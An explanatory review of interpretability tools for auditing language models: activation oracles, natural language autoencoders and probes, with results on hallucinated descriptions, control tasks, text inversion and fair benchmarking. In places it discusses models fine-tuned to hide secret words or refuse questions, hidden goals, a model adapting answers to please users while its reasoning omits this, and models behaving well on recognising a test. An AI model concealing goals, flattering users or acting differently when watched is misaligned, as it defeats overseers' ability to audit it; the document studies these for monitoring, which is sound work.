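Making an oracle's answers less vague can also make it invent more. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, better training questions led the oracle to make more specific claims, but at first it also invented more. With the other changes, its score for avoiding inventions then rose from 68.8% to 84.6%. The full recipe also raised its score for specific answers from 0.076 to 0.205, where 0 is chance. The relative gain is large, but many answers remain vague.

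Giving the oracle more activations also helps. The same team asked why Qwen3-8B was about to revise its reasoning and had a judge grade the answers out of 5. The original oracle scored 1.26 with one activation and 2.10 with the last 50. It needed about 20 activations to match Qwen reading the whole text. It also made things up less, roughly in proportion to the number of activations, possibly because the relevant information is spread over many tokens. More activations also make text inversion easier, so the higher score doesn't necessarily mean that the oracle read more of the target's reasoning.

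Jakkli and colleagues did find some tasks on which the oracles worked. For example, when the researchers slightly changed the target's activations, the oracles could detect the change before it showed in the target's text.

### Asking the same question ten times

An auditor can reduce made-up answers by asking the oracle the same question several times and keeping only the answers it gives consistently. *Building Better Activation Oracles* tests this on the secret-word task. With a single activation as input, one answer is right 46.6% of the time. If the auditor samples ten answers per item and keeps only the items where at least eight agree, accuracy rises to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the items remain.

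Out of 1,000 items, then, a single answer would be right on 466 and wrong on 534. The filter keeps 194 answers, of which about 183 are right and 11 are wrong. The auditor has far fewer wrong answers to follow up but gets no answer on 806 items, including roughly 280 that a single answer would have got right.

The filter selects for consistent answers, which can still be false. If the oracle gives a word with a probability of 0.9 each time, the word appears at least eight times in ten samples 93% of the time. With a probability of 0.5, this happens only about 5% of the time, and both figures are the same whether the word is right or wrong. An oracle that returns the same few numbers for every arithmetic problem could therefore pass the filter with a false answer. The 94.3% applies to secret words, and an auditor would need known cases of another concept to find out whether agreement works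 as well for that concept.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues similarly advise NLA users to look for themes that recur across descriptions instead of relying on single claims. This approach has the same weakness, because an NLA can make the same mistake repeatedly.

### More training and uneven gains

There is fairly good evidence that more varied training helps. The Activation Oracle usually did best when trained on all three kinds of data. It also did better with Karvonen and colleagues' full set of a million examples than with 400,000 examples of the same mixture. Training Predictive Concept Decoders on more web text made them better at recognising jailbreaks. On the most complicated disguise, success appeared only at about 72 million tokens.

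But the encoder's concepts stopped becoming much easier to interpret after about 100 million tokens. *Building Better Activation Oracles* also warns that an oracle can keep getting better at predicting nearby tokens by learning surface patterns, without getting better at anything an auditor needs.

The decline that Bazzani and Mossing saw in two NLA skills was part of a mixed pattern over twelve training runs of 500 steps each:

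| Task | First 100 steps | After that |
|---|---|---|
| Naming a secret word | Improved | Improved for most of training |
| Naming a concept inserted into the activations | Improved | Improved for most of training |
| Telling whether a misleading hint caused a wrong answer | Improved | Little change |
| Estimating a blog author's age group | Improved | Little change |
| Dating a passage of old prose | Improved | Declined |
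| Naming the method used on a maths problem | Improved | Declined |

They give three possible reasons for a lack of progress. Training for reconstruction may not reward reporting the information, as they suggest for the two declines. The activations may not contain the information, as seems likely for the author's age, which is comparatively hard to infer from the text even for Opus 4.8. Or the NLA may not have learned to report it yet. More training of the same kind would help only in the last case.

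The premise about training is therefore more convincing for variety than for length. A team also can't judge an NLA by its reconstruction score, which was still improving during the declines.

### Identifying an activation and describing it truly

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* distinguishes identification, which is picking out the activation a description belongs to, from discrimination, which is telling a true description of an activation from a false one. Training a natural language autoencoder (NLA) rewards identification, because the description only has to lead the reconstructor back to the right vector. Training never compares a true description with a false one.

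Denamganaï, who wrote the paper, tests both with the NLA's own reconstructor. For an activation h and a candidate description c, the score is

score(c) = cos(h, reconstructor(c))

In the comparisons described earlier, the NLA's original description counts as the true one. It always outscored descriptions of other conversations, but it outscored copies of itself with one false claim only 60.2% of the time.

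The 60.2% comes from only 35 conversations and has a standard error of 6.7 percentage points. That puts it about 1.5 standard errors above 50%, which is not clearly above chance. With four times as many conversations, the same score would be three standard errors above chance. There may still be a weak signal, since the original won between 48.0% and 50.9% of the comparisons when Denamganaï replaced single words mechanically, without making sure that a claim became false.

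The reconstruction seems to depend much more on a description's wording than on its truth. Lightly rewording a description while keeping every claim true increased the angle between the reconstruction and the activation by 1.78 degrees on average, compared with 0.06 degrees for making one claim false.

The test favours the NLA in one respect, because the reconstructor was trained together with the verbaliser and can compare each description with the real activation. A human auditor has only the description and would probably find it even harder to tell which claims are true.

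The result has other limits. Denamganaï assumes that the NLA's original description is true, but editing a claim that was already false might not make the description worse. The study covers one published NLA and tests only claims that a reader can check against the transcript, such as whether a user asked about trademarks or copyright. It doesn't test claims about what the model intends, which matter most in an audit, and the NLA could do better or worse on those.

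Šekrst and Geld reach a similar conclusion by argument instead of experiment. They imagine a description that makes two claims, that the state is active on words like "sorry" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough to locate the activation. Replacing the second with a false purpose changes the score only as much as the new words move the reconstruction. They also point out that the rate of invented claims stayed flat as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their NLAs. If reconstruction strongly rewarded truth, that rate should have fallen.

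Some researchers prefer tests that change the model's internal state. In one test, researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. An analysis of its features suggested that it first worked out "Texas" and then "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If it had still answered "Austin", the result would have counted against this explanation.

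Šekrst and Geld doubt that such checks are available where auditors most need them, since nobody can observe whether a released model has a hidden goal. This may be too pessimistic, because an auditor can still predict what a hidden goal would make the model do, change the relevant activations and see whether its behaviour changes as expected. That would not prove that the model has the goal, but it could rule out many invented descriptions.

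### Oracles that cannot name their own word

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* finds that training an oracle on a fine-tuned model's activations can make the oracle worse at detecting what an auditor is looking for in that model. The study fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words (leaf, moon, wave, flag or book) and trained oracles on the original model and on the copies. The table shows the results for copies that learned only to play the word game and give hints.

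| Oracle trained on | Named the exact word | Named the word or something close |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A copy hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A copy hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

On copies that learned to refuse questions about the secret, all the oracles did worse and the differences were smaller.

The oracle fails on the word hidden in the model it was trained on. When a copy had both "leaf" and "moon" as hidden words, an oracle trained on a leaf model assigned a low probability to "leaf" and a much higher one to "moon". An oracle trained on a moon model did the reverse. A possible explanation is that "moon" was present in all of the moon oracle's training activations. Its presence therefore couldn't help the oracle choose between stored answers, and the oracle may have learned to ignore it.

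The information does reach the oracle. A probe on the oracle's own activations still identified the word far more often than chance. Undoing the changes from training in layers 18 to 23 raised the probability of the word more than undoing them in any other group of layers. The oracle therefore seems to lose the word between its internal state and its answer.

Probes on the fine-tuned copies' activations identified the hidden word almost perfectly, but they may have done so by identifying individual copies. There were four copies for each word, and activations from the same copy appeared in both the training and the test data. If fine-tuning leaves a distinctive trace in each copy, a probe could learn to associate that trace with "moon" without detecting anything about the moon. The probes were also highly accurate when the prompt had nothing to do with the word, which fits this explanation.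 A better test would train the probe on three of the moon copies and test it on the fourth.

The probes also had an easier task, since they chose among five words and "none" while the oracles could name any word. The evidence for the blind spot doesn't depend on the probe result, because the oracle trained on the original model could read the same activations. An auditor should therefore start with that oracle, which also avoids having to train a new one. If an oracle doesn't mention a concept, that is weak evidence that the concept is absent.

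### From a reader's finding to a probe

Once a reader has suggested a concept, a team can label examples and train a probe for it. Suppose auditors use an NLA on a chatbot's transcripts, and several descriptions suggest that the model notices a medical danger but treats it as background to a writing task, as it might with the paracetamol message. The auditors would first need to define the concept, for instance as "the model has recognised a danger that its reply will not mention". They could then collect conversations with and without hidden dangers, label them, fit a probe and test it on new conversations.

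The labels should come from something other than the NLA. The auditors can check whether a reply mentions the danger. To find out whether the model recognised the danger, they can ask it in a separate run, although this is only indirect evidence. If they copied labels from the NLA's descriptions, the probe would learn any mistakes the NLA makes consistently. Keeping only descriptions that agree would remove some of the mistakes but leave mostly easy examples.

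Each of the 32,768 concepts in the encoder of a Predictive Concept Decoder is already a linear probe. Huang and colleagues tested how well these concepts covered facts about users, such as marital status. For each fact, they fitted a threshold to every concept and reported the held-out accuracy of the best one. A team could do the same for a newly discovered problem without training a new probe, and would need labels only to choose the concept and the threshold.

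With 32,768 candidate concepts, some will look good by luck. Suppose a team has five positive and five negative examples, and a useless concept ranks them at random. The chance that it separates them perfectly, in either direction, is 2 in 252, so if all 32,768 concepts were useless, about 260 would still separate them perfectly. With ten examples of each kind, the chance falls to 2 in 184,756, and the expected number falls below one. The exact numbers would differ for real concepts, because many are zero on most texts. The team still needs separate examples to test the concept it selects.

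Rare problems are hard to discover. If a problem occurs in one transcript in a thousand, and the NLA's descriptions include it for a fifth of those, describing 1,000 random transcripts has an 18% chance of revealing it. A 90% chance requires about 11,500 transcripts, which would cost about $6,000 at the earlier price of 52 cents per long transcript.

A probe can make further examples easier to find. After confirming a few positives, the team can train a rough probe, run it on all its stored activations and read the highest-scoring transcripts. Any new positives are used to train the next version of the probe. Tyagi and Heimersheim's results suggest that a handful of positives can be enough to start, at least for an easy concept such as spam. The probe will tend to find cases that resemble the first ones, so the team should also keep describing some randomly chosen transcripts.

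## What a correct answer shows about the model's internals

Suppose an activation reader answers, correctly, that the user who sent the paracetamol message is at risk. For a team that wants to find such users, a correct answer is enough. An auditor may instead want to know what the chatbot made of the message, and for that purpose the answer is ambiguous, because it could reflect any of these facts:

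- The text contains enough evidence to tell that the user is at risk.
- The chatbot's activations contain this information in a form that a probe or reader can decode.
- The chatbot uses the information, so its reply would be different if that part of its internal state were different.

The text can contain a concept that a probe can't decode. In Alain and Bengio's work on image networks, a person could name the object in a picture, but a linear probe on the unprocessed input was wrong 99% of the time.

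A model can also hold information without using it. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a black square next to a wrong option. They collected 438 questions on which Qwen chose the same wrong answer with and without the square. The activations over the square presumably encode that the option is marked, but the mark did not determine the answer.

### The argument from computation

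A simple argument limits what activations can add to the text:

1. The text and the model's weights together determine the activations.
2. Processing data can't add information to it.
3. So the activations add nothing for someone who knows the text and the weights and has unlimited computing power.
4. Real readers have limited computing power, and most of them don't know the target's weights.

Any advantage from reading activations must therefore come from computation the target has already done or from facts stored in its weights. The paracetamol message could involve the first. Two tablets every couple of hours is about 16 over a waking day, twice the usual limit of eight. If the chatbot has calculated this, a reader may find the result in the activations without repeating the calculation. The secret words in the fine-tuned models are an example of the second, because they appear nowhere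 in the prompt.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, give the formal version. If T is a property of the text, S is the text and R is the activations, the mutual information

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

is the amount by which knowing R reduces the uncertainty H about T. Premise 2 is a theorem, the data-processing inequality, and it gives I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S). They also argue that BERT, a language model from 2018, almost certainly gives every sentence a different set of vectors. In principle one could then recover the sentence from the vectors, so the two contain exactly the same information. They conclude that probing for properties of a text may not be well founded until researchers define what makes information easy to extract.

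The inequality changes slightly when the label T describes the model instead of the text. The activations are a function of S and the weights W, so they can contain more information about T than S does, but never more than S and W combined. Examples of such labels are a secret word and whether the chatbot would have answered differently without some sentence in the prompt.

### Information that a limited reader can use

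*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines usable information in a way that takes the reader's limits into account. In one example, an army intercepts encrypted messages that have high mutual information with the enemy's plans but are useless to anyone who can't decrypt them.

The definition starts from a set V of predictors that the reader is able to use, such as all logistic regressions. If f[x](y) is the probability that predictor f gives to the true label y after seeing x, then

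H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[x](y) that any f in V can reach

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Here H_V(Y) is the same quantity for predictors that see no input. With no limit on V, usable information equals mutual information.

Suppose the concept is "the dose is wrong for the patient", and an early layer has one entry for the dose (1 for an adult dose, −1 for a child's) and one for the patient (1 for an adult, −1 for a child). A later layer multiplies the two entries.

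| Message | Wrong dose? | Dose entry | Patient entry | Product, at the later layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult dose for an adult | No | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Adult dose for a child | Yes | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Child's dose for an adult | Yes | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Child's dose for a child | No | −1 | −1 | 1 |

No weighted sum of the first two entries separates the classes. At the early layer, logistic regression can do no better than answer 0.5 every time. That leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, the same as without the activation, so the usable information is 0. At the later layer, the product separates the classes perfectly, so the usable information is 1 bit. The mutual information is 1 bit at both layers. Computation can create usable information, as decrypting a message does, even though it can't create mutual information.

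To compare activations with text, one needs to know how much the activations add for a reader that already has the text. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) covers this case with conditional usable information:

I_V(activations → Y | text) = H_V(Y | text) − H_V(Y | text, activations)

If a reader answers correctly 90% of the time using only the text, and its probabilities match this accuracy, it has 0.47 bits of uncertainty left. If the activations raise its accuracy to 95%, the uncertainty falls to 0.29 bits, so they add 0.18 bits. A stronger reader might reach 95% from the text alone and gain nothing from the activations. A gain measured with one reader may therefore not hold for a better one.

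Under this definition, the claim that "the model represents danger" is also incomplete unless it specifies a reader. A linear probe is a reasonable choice because each part of the next layer, like the probe, begins by taking weighted sums of the activation. Information it can decode is at least in a form that the model could easily use.

### Control tasks

A probe with enough weights and labels could also learn a concept itself, from activations that contain little more than the words of the text. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to assign each word in a sentence one of 45 part-of-speech tags, such as noun or adjective. They then trained the same kind of probe on a control task, in which every word in the vocabulary has a tag drawn at random, so "bank" might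 get tag 17 in every sentence. A probe can learn these random tags only by memorising the tag for each word.

Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

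The large network is barely more accurate than the linear probe on real tags but much better at memorising random ones, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence that ELMo encodes the real tags. Cutting the network to 10 hidden units restored much of its selectivity (the gap between its accuracy on real and random tags), but dropout, the usual way of restraining such probes, did not.

Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. A linear probe for part of speech was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but it was less selective on the first (26.0) than on the second (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word itself, which is a strong clue to its part of speech.

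Pimentel and colleagues reject the distinction between a probe finding a property in the activations and a probe learning the task. A probe's error gives an upper limit on the uncertainty about the property that remains given the activations, so the most accurate probe, however complex, gives the best estimate of the information they contain about it. This is the right view for a team that only needs a good detector, but it doesn't help an auditor who wants to know how much of the work the model has done rather than the probe.

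*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a different objection. Its probe, which uses a language model and a prompt, reached 74.5% on a control task, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on real tags. Judged by selectivity, it was the worst probe in the study, although other tests suggested the opposite. Control tasks rest on the assumption that activations can't contain the random labels, but each label depends on the word's identity, which activations do contain. High accuracy on a control task may therefore partly reflect how easy it is to identify words from the activations.

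A probe can be highly selective even if it relies on a feature that is only correlated with the target property. Barez and colleagues therefore overstate what selectivity shows when they write that high selectivity indicates that the activations really encode the target property. In the earlier training set, every at-risk message is about medicine and has activation (1, 3), and every harmless message is about something else and has activation (−1, −3). The probe gets 100% on the real labels. If each message gets a random label instead, the probe can do little better than 50%, because all medical messages have the same activation, and so do all the others. Its selectivity is therefore about 50 points, even though its score depends mostly on whether a message is about medicine.

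Researchers can control for a specific correlate if they have thought of it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which activations from a chain of thought let a model recover the answer when researchers copy them into another run. Activations early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. As a control, the researchers shuffled the labels among activations from the same position and trained new probes. A probe that detected only position would score equally well on the shuffled labels. All 50 real probes had higher AUROCs than their controls, by an average of 0.284 on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.263 on Qwen2.5-7B.

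The same method would reveal the problem with the medicine probe. Shuffling labels within the medical messages or within the non-medical messages changes nothing, because every message in a group has the same label. The control probe would therefore also score 100%, giving a selectivity of 0.

### Changing the activations

No control task can show that the model uses what the probe decodes. Suppose an activation has two entries that are both 1 when the user is at risk and both −1 otherwise. A probe reads the second entry and is always right. The next layer computes

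warning = 3x₁ + 0x₂

and the chatbot adds a warning to its reply if the result is positive. The chatbot ignores the entry that the probe reads. More test messages wouldn't reveal this, because the entries agree in all of them. An intervention reveals it at once. Changing x₂ from 1 to −1 leaves the result at 3, while changing x₁ turns it into −3 and removes the warning.

In the study of evaluation awareness, adding a direction to the activations made the model use its section sign far more often, although the same direction was a poor detector on most of the data. This shows that the direction can influence the behaviour, but not that the model normally relies on it, since a large enough addition can produce activations that never occur in ordinary use. Replacing a value with one from a real message, as in the swap of Texas for California, avoids some of this problem.

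Researchers can also change the text, as Bazzani and Mossing did to test whether an NLA can reveal that a hint misled the target. They gave Qwen3-8B prompts of 31 multiple-choice questions. A black square marked the correct option in the first 30 and a wrong option in the last. They asked the last question five times with the square and five times without. They classed the hint as influencing the answer if Qwen chose the marked option with the square and the correct one without it, and as not influencing it if Qwen gave the same wrong answer with and without the square. They kept 438 questions of each type, matched for difficulty. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged each question's type from the NLA's description of the activation at the last square.

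In an earlier version of this test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked whether the square marked the right answer, which anyone can check from the text. In the new version, the question is what Qwen would have done with a different text. Scores levelled off early in the NLA's training, and none of Bazzani and Mossing's improvements to the NLA raised them. One of their explanations is that the activations carry little information about what Qwen would have done otherwise.

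### Text inversion

An activation reader can answer correctly by text inversion or from its own general knowledge, without using knowledge stored in the target. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Millicent Li and colleagues tested whether readers also convey privileged information, which they define as information that one can get from a model's internal states but not by prompting the model.

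The first test was a standard one in which the target reads a text that mentions, for example, a country, and the reader has to name that country's currency. The other five categories of question include athletes' sports and the companies behind products. Llama-3.1-8B served as both target and reader. It was right 64% of the time from the activations after training on the LatentQA data, and also 64% of the time when it was given the text instead, without that training. Patchscopes reached 38%. A second model, Ministral-8B, did better from the text (68%) than a trained reader did from its activations (61%).

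Li and colleagues then trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to rebuild a text from its activations. They gave the rebuilt text to an ordinary Llama, which again got about 64% right. Rebuilding the text would thus be enough to explain the LatentQA reader's score, though this result doesn't prove that the reader works that way. A high score on this test is therefore weak evidence about what the target model knows.

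### PersonaQA

A better test needs facts that are in the target's weights but not in the prompt or the reader's weights. Li and colleagues invented people, gave each a country of origin, a favourite food and four other attributes, and fine-tuned the target on their biographies and on interviews with them. The target then processed a prompt containing a person's name, and the reader had to name that person's attributes.

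This dataset, called PersonaQA, has three versions. In the first, the attributes fit the name, so a person with a Portuguese name might come from Brazil. In the second, the attributes are shuffled among the people. In the third, both the names and the attributes are fantasy words. The table shows accuracy averaged over the six attributes, with Llama-3.1-8B as the target.

| Version | Name as text, no activations | Patchscopes | LatentQA reader |
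|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes fit the name | 15.2% | 22.7% | 32.7% |
| Attributes shuffled | 1.2% | 11.8% | 3.5% |
| Fantasy names and attributes | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The LatentQA reader does well on the first version but loses most of that accuracy when the name no longer hints at the answer. On the shuffled version, its answers matched the original attributes better than those the target had learned, which suggests that it based its answers on the names. Patchscopes probably scored its 11.8% by luck. It produces one output per layer of the reader and gets credit if any of them is right, which helps when there are few possible answers, as with sports.

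Li and colleagues also ran an experiment to separate what the reader had learned from what the target had learned. When they trained both models on the fantasy facts, the LatentQA reader averaged 24%. When they trained only the reader on them, it averaged 27%. The target had no information about these people in the second case, so the reader must have recovered the names from the target's activations and supplied the rest from its own training.

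The failures on PersonaQA are partly due to what the target's activations contain. A logistic-regression probe on those activations, trained on some of the fantasy people and tested on others, averaged only 25%. A model can state a fact when asked even if that fact isn't available in its activations as soon as it processes the person's name.

Karvonen and colleagues later got better results with Activation Oracles. They wrote their own shuffled version, with 100 people and 500 biographies and interviews for each. The target read "My name is" followed by a name, and the oracle answered open questions about the person. Accuracy on the open models rose from about 5% for an untrained copy to about 14% with the full training data, and it was 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5. Recovering only the name would give the oracle almost no help with these questions, so the scores are evidence that it sometimes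 reads facts stored in the target's weights.

A score of 14% is hard to judge because often only three to five people share an attribute, too few to train a probe that would show how much information the activations contain. The targets' knowledge was also fragile, since they answered over 80% of open questions about the people correctly but were near chance when the researchers rephrased the questions as yes or no. Haiku's higher score may reflect how it learned the facts or how the researchers trained its oracle. The mixture of training data made no clear difference to that score.

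Other tests that rule out text inversion have been less favourable. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* includes one in which a model changes its answer to suit the user but writes a chain of thought that never mentions the user. The released oracles couldn't reliably distinguish these cases from honest reasoning. They did better at explaining why a model was about to revise its reasoning, but edits to the text suggested that they were mostly repeating nearby keywords. On topics that Chinese models censor, the oracles' answers came mostly from their own knowledge.

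### Knowledge that a model has but does not report

PersonaQA concerns facts stored in the weights. Other tests concern computation the model has already done. In these, Qwen3-8B identified an author's age group, native language or period better from an NLA's descriptions than from the text itself. Bazzani and Mossing chose these attributes because they help a model predict the next word, but training as an assistant probably doesn't teach the model to report them.

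They used 901 blog posts by authors in three age groups, 849 English essays by writers with nine native languages, and 996 passages of prose from three periods between 1700 and 1920. They removed texts that stated or directly implied the answer.

The descriptions seem to have worked better because Qwen had trouble turning its own activations into an answer. The text and the weights cannot explain the difference, since Qwen had the full text in one condition, and reading it would have produced much the same activations that the NLA described. In Xu and colleagues' terms, the descriptions made information that Qwen already had usable.

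Another possible explanation is that the verbaliser learned to comment on things like the age of the prose before reinforcement learning, when it was trained to imitate Claude Sonnet 4.6's notes on each text. It could then recover some of the text from the activations and work out the period itself. A fairer comparison would train a copy of Qwen on the same notes with the text as input. If that copy did as well as the NLA, the result would be better evidence of what the training taught than of latent knowledge.

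An NLA could add less for a reader like Claude Opus 4.8, which did much better from the text alone. Bazzani and Mossing expect these tests to work only for models of roughly Qwen3-8B's ability. To test a more capable target model, researchers would have to find attributes that the model can't report when asked.

### Predicting the effect of an edit

*Would this change your answer?* tests whether activation tools help a strong text reader explain ordinary behaviour. Its labels come from experiments that edit the prompt and measure how often the behaviour still occurs. The researchers sampled 30 responses to each of several thousand prompts, mostly from real conversations. Claude Opus 4.6 searched these responses for unexpected behaviour, then ran 10 to 15 experiments on each case.

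When Gemma-3-27B explained a script containing a function called randomNum(max, min), it claimed in 26 of 30 responses that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9. The correct range is 2 to 11. Gemma had relied on the parameter names instead of the arithmetic. After the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", it made the mistake in 1 of 30 responses.

Each test item pairs a transcript with a claim that a certain edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. For true claims, the measured change was at least 50 points, and for false ones it was at most 15. The false claims are hard to dismiss because they come from edits that Opus had selected as worth trying.

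A predictor judged each claim from the transcript alone or from the transcript and one of three tools. One tool was an Activation Oracle, which the predictor could ask questions. The other two showed either NLA descriptions or labelled SAE features for up to 32 tokens that the predictor chose per call. The researchers didn't let it change the prompt or the activations, because that would have amounted to running the experiment. The table shows AUROCs on 1,294 claims about Gemma.

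| Predictor | Transcript only | With oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and the NLA and SAE made Gemini clearly worse. The tools didn't help with Qwen3-8B as the target either. For Gemma, the researchers found no gain from varying the number of calls and tokens, or from having Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising the prompts and settings for each tool.

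The predictors did use the tools' output. In one case, Gemma gave a wrong explanation of a code snippet, and Opus had to estimate how likely Gemma was to give the same explanation if it saw the snippet without its context. The NLA's descriptions repeated the wrong explanation at every token and never mentioned the context. Opus correctly raised its estimate from 0.25 to 0.72. In another case, Gemma had copied the channel name "xqc" from an unrelated default setting. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and Opus wrongly concluded that Gemma had chosen the name because xQc is a famous streamer.

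Overall, the NLA made Opus more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones.

The main problem seems to be that the descriptions cover the cause and the behaviour but not the connection between them. A judge checked a sample of 479 true claims and found an NLA description that stated the causal link for only three of them. Weaker hints appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but adding them to the transcript-only prediction raised its AUROC by only 0.001. The researchers think that activations alone may not contain such links and that finding them may require the weights. Alternatively, the activations may contain the links but current tools miss them.

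They also tested whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than another model does. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on about 24,000 labelled claims about Qwen, and did the same with claims about Llama. In both cases, the model predicting itself did no better than the other. An earlier study of the same two models had found an advantage for self-prediction on questions with planted hints, so the matter is unsettled.

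### Why the auditing games came out differently

The same kinds of tools did help in auditing games. The counterfactual study attributes this to where the evidence lies. Narrow fine-tuning tends to leave content in the activations that has no source in the prompt, so an auditor can find a secret word by looking for a concept that is active when the reply begins but appears nowhere in the conversation. The cause of an ordinary behaviour is usually something in the prompt, such as parameter names, so it doesn't stand out among the active concepts, and a text reader can see it too.

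This fits the argument from computation. In the games, the activations reveal facts from the weights that a text reader cannot see. In the counterfactual study, the transcript already contains the likely causes, and the predictor has to work out which one mattered. Activations from a single run give no direct evidence of what would happen in a different run.

The negative result may not extend to every audit. The study covers only behaviours with a cause that a simple edit can isolate, and for these an auditor could run the edit instead. Nobody knows how well a perfect predictor could do without running the edit. Auditors need activation tools more when no such experiment is available, for example to find out whether a model behaved well because it silently recognised a test. The researchers treat their result as a bad sign for those cases but not as direct evidence about them.

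They also question how much the NLA contributed to four published investigations by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, including the one in which a model answered an English prompt in Russian. To test this, they described each behaviour to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5 without giving the cause and asked for five hypotheses. For each behaviour and model, the first three hypotheses included the cause that the NLA had revealed in at least 60% of attempts. For the Russian replies, Opus 4.1 included it in the first three in every attempt and Opus 4.5 in six out of ten. A text reader could therefore have suggested these causes once someone had noticed the behaviour, but the auditor would still have had to find out which suggestion was right.

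## How to compare the two fairly

Activation Oracles beat earlier tools in auditing games but added nothing beyond a transcript in the counterfactual study, so the outcome of a comparison can depend on how researchers set it up. A fair comparison fixes the question and the budget in advance, gives each method the same input, labels and compute, tunes each equally well, and scores them with the same metric.

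### The same input

The number of activations an oracle receives can determine whether it outperforms a model that reads the text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* includes a test of explaining why Qwen3-8B was about to revise its reasoning. The original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with one activation, which was lower than Qwen scored from the full text, and 2.10 with fifty, which was higher. The team now gives oracles at least 20 positions by default and recommends that others do the same when comparing them with text readers.

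More activations don't always help. On the secret-word task, Karvonen and colleagues got their best results from a single activation, taken at the marker that opens the assistant's reply. The choice of positions therefore needs tuning for each task.

Giving both methods the same few tokens can also be unfair to the text reader. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, an earlier write-up of the study by Jakkli and colleagues, an oracle received activations over fragments such as ". Wait" and chose from four options why the model had changed its line of reasoning. It was right on 66% of 15 questions, compared with 47% for a language model that read the same fragments as text, a difference of about three questions. But an activation over "Wait" can carry information from all the text before it, very little of which can be inferred from the word alone. On open questions about such changes,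 a language model that saw only the fragments got 0 of 181 right, and one that also saw the user's prompt got 51. A text reader should get all the text up to the last position that the activation reader receives.

### Labels in the reader's own training

An oracle used "without labels" may already have trained on labelled examples of the concept being tested. The oracle built by Karvonen and colleagues trained on 48,000 sentiment examples, so if a team compared it with a sentiment probe trained on 500 labelled reviews, the oracle would have had far more labelled data. The same problem would arise with the concepts in its other six classification sets, which cover true and false statements, factual relations, gender, whether one sentence follows from another, named entities and tense.

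The oracle was therefore also tested on seven classification sets left out of its training, including news topics and the language of a sentence. This removes the overlap in concept but not in format, because the oracle had still been trained on 336,000 examples with yes/no questions.

Counting all 336,000 labels toward one concept would be just as misleading, since the oracle can draw on them for every question. Researchers should report how many labels the reader has seen for the test concept or a closely related one, and how many they still have to produce. If the reader's training data overlaps with the test concept, they can retrain it without the overlapping data or choose another concept. Overlap doesn't always help, though. Oracles trained on models with a hidden word became worse at naming that word.

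Text readers have the same problem, and it is harder to check for. The film reviews that Tillman and Mossing used date from 2005, so GPT-4o's training data may include some of them with their ratings. Testing on conversations written after the reader was trained would avoid this.

Reporting trained and untrained methods separately also helps. *When “Just Read the Chain of Thought” Fails*, which covers five of the tasks in the testbed by Ivanova and colleagues, calls methods trained on task data "artisanal" and the others "off-the-shelf".

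### The same total cost

Suppose 1,000 of a service's million daily conversations involve an at-risk user, and a text reader can check only a tenth of the million. The reader catches 80% of the at-risk cases it reads, while a probe that flags the highest-scoring tenth of all conversations catches 75%. Although the reader is more accurate, it finds only about 80 cases if it checks a random tenth, compared with the probe's 750. If the reader instead checks the conversations the probe flags, and their errors are independent, together they find about 600 cases, with far fewer false alarms than the probe alone.

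Comparing the two methods at a single budget can favour whichever one suits that budget. Researchers should therefore plot accuracy against the total resources used, including those for labels, training and queries. They can vary this total by changing the size of the reader, the length of its reasoning or the share of messages it checks.

Training on the same amount of data doesn't guarantee equal compute. *Building Better Activation Oracles* trained every version in its main comparison on 50 million tokens, but using activations from five layers makes the input longer and can increase training time.

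### The same effort on tuning

Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues tried 50 settings for each type of probe and kept the one with the best validation score. They then tried 99 thresholds on the validation data and used the best one, unchanged, in all tests, including those on new kinds of data. For GPT-5.2, they tried several versions of the prompt, which is less tuning than the probes got. However, in *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short*, even optimised prompts were often not enough.

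Trying more variants of one method than of the other also distorts any comparison based on validation scores. If the scores have a standard error of 0.03, the best of 50 equally good settings will look about 0.07 better than it is, and the best of five equally good prompts will look about 0.035 better.

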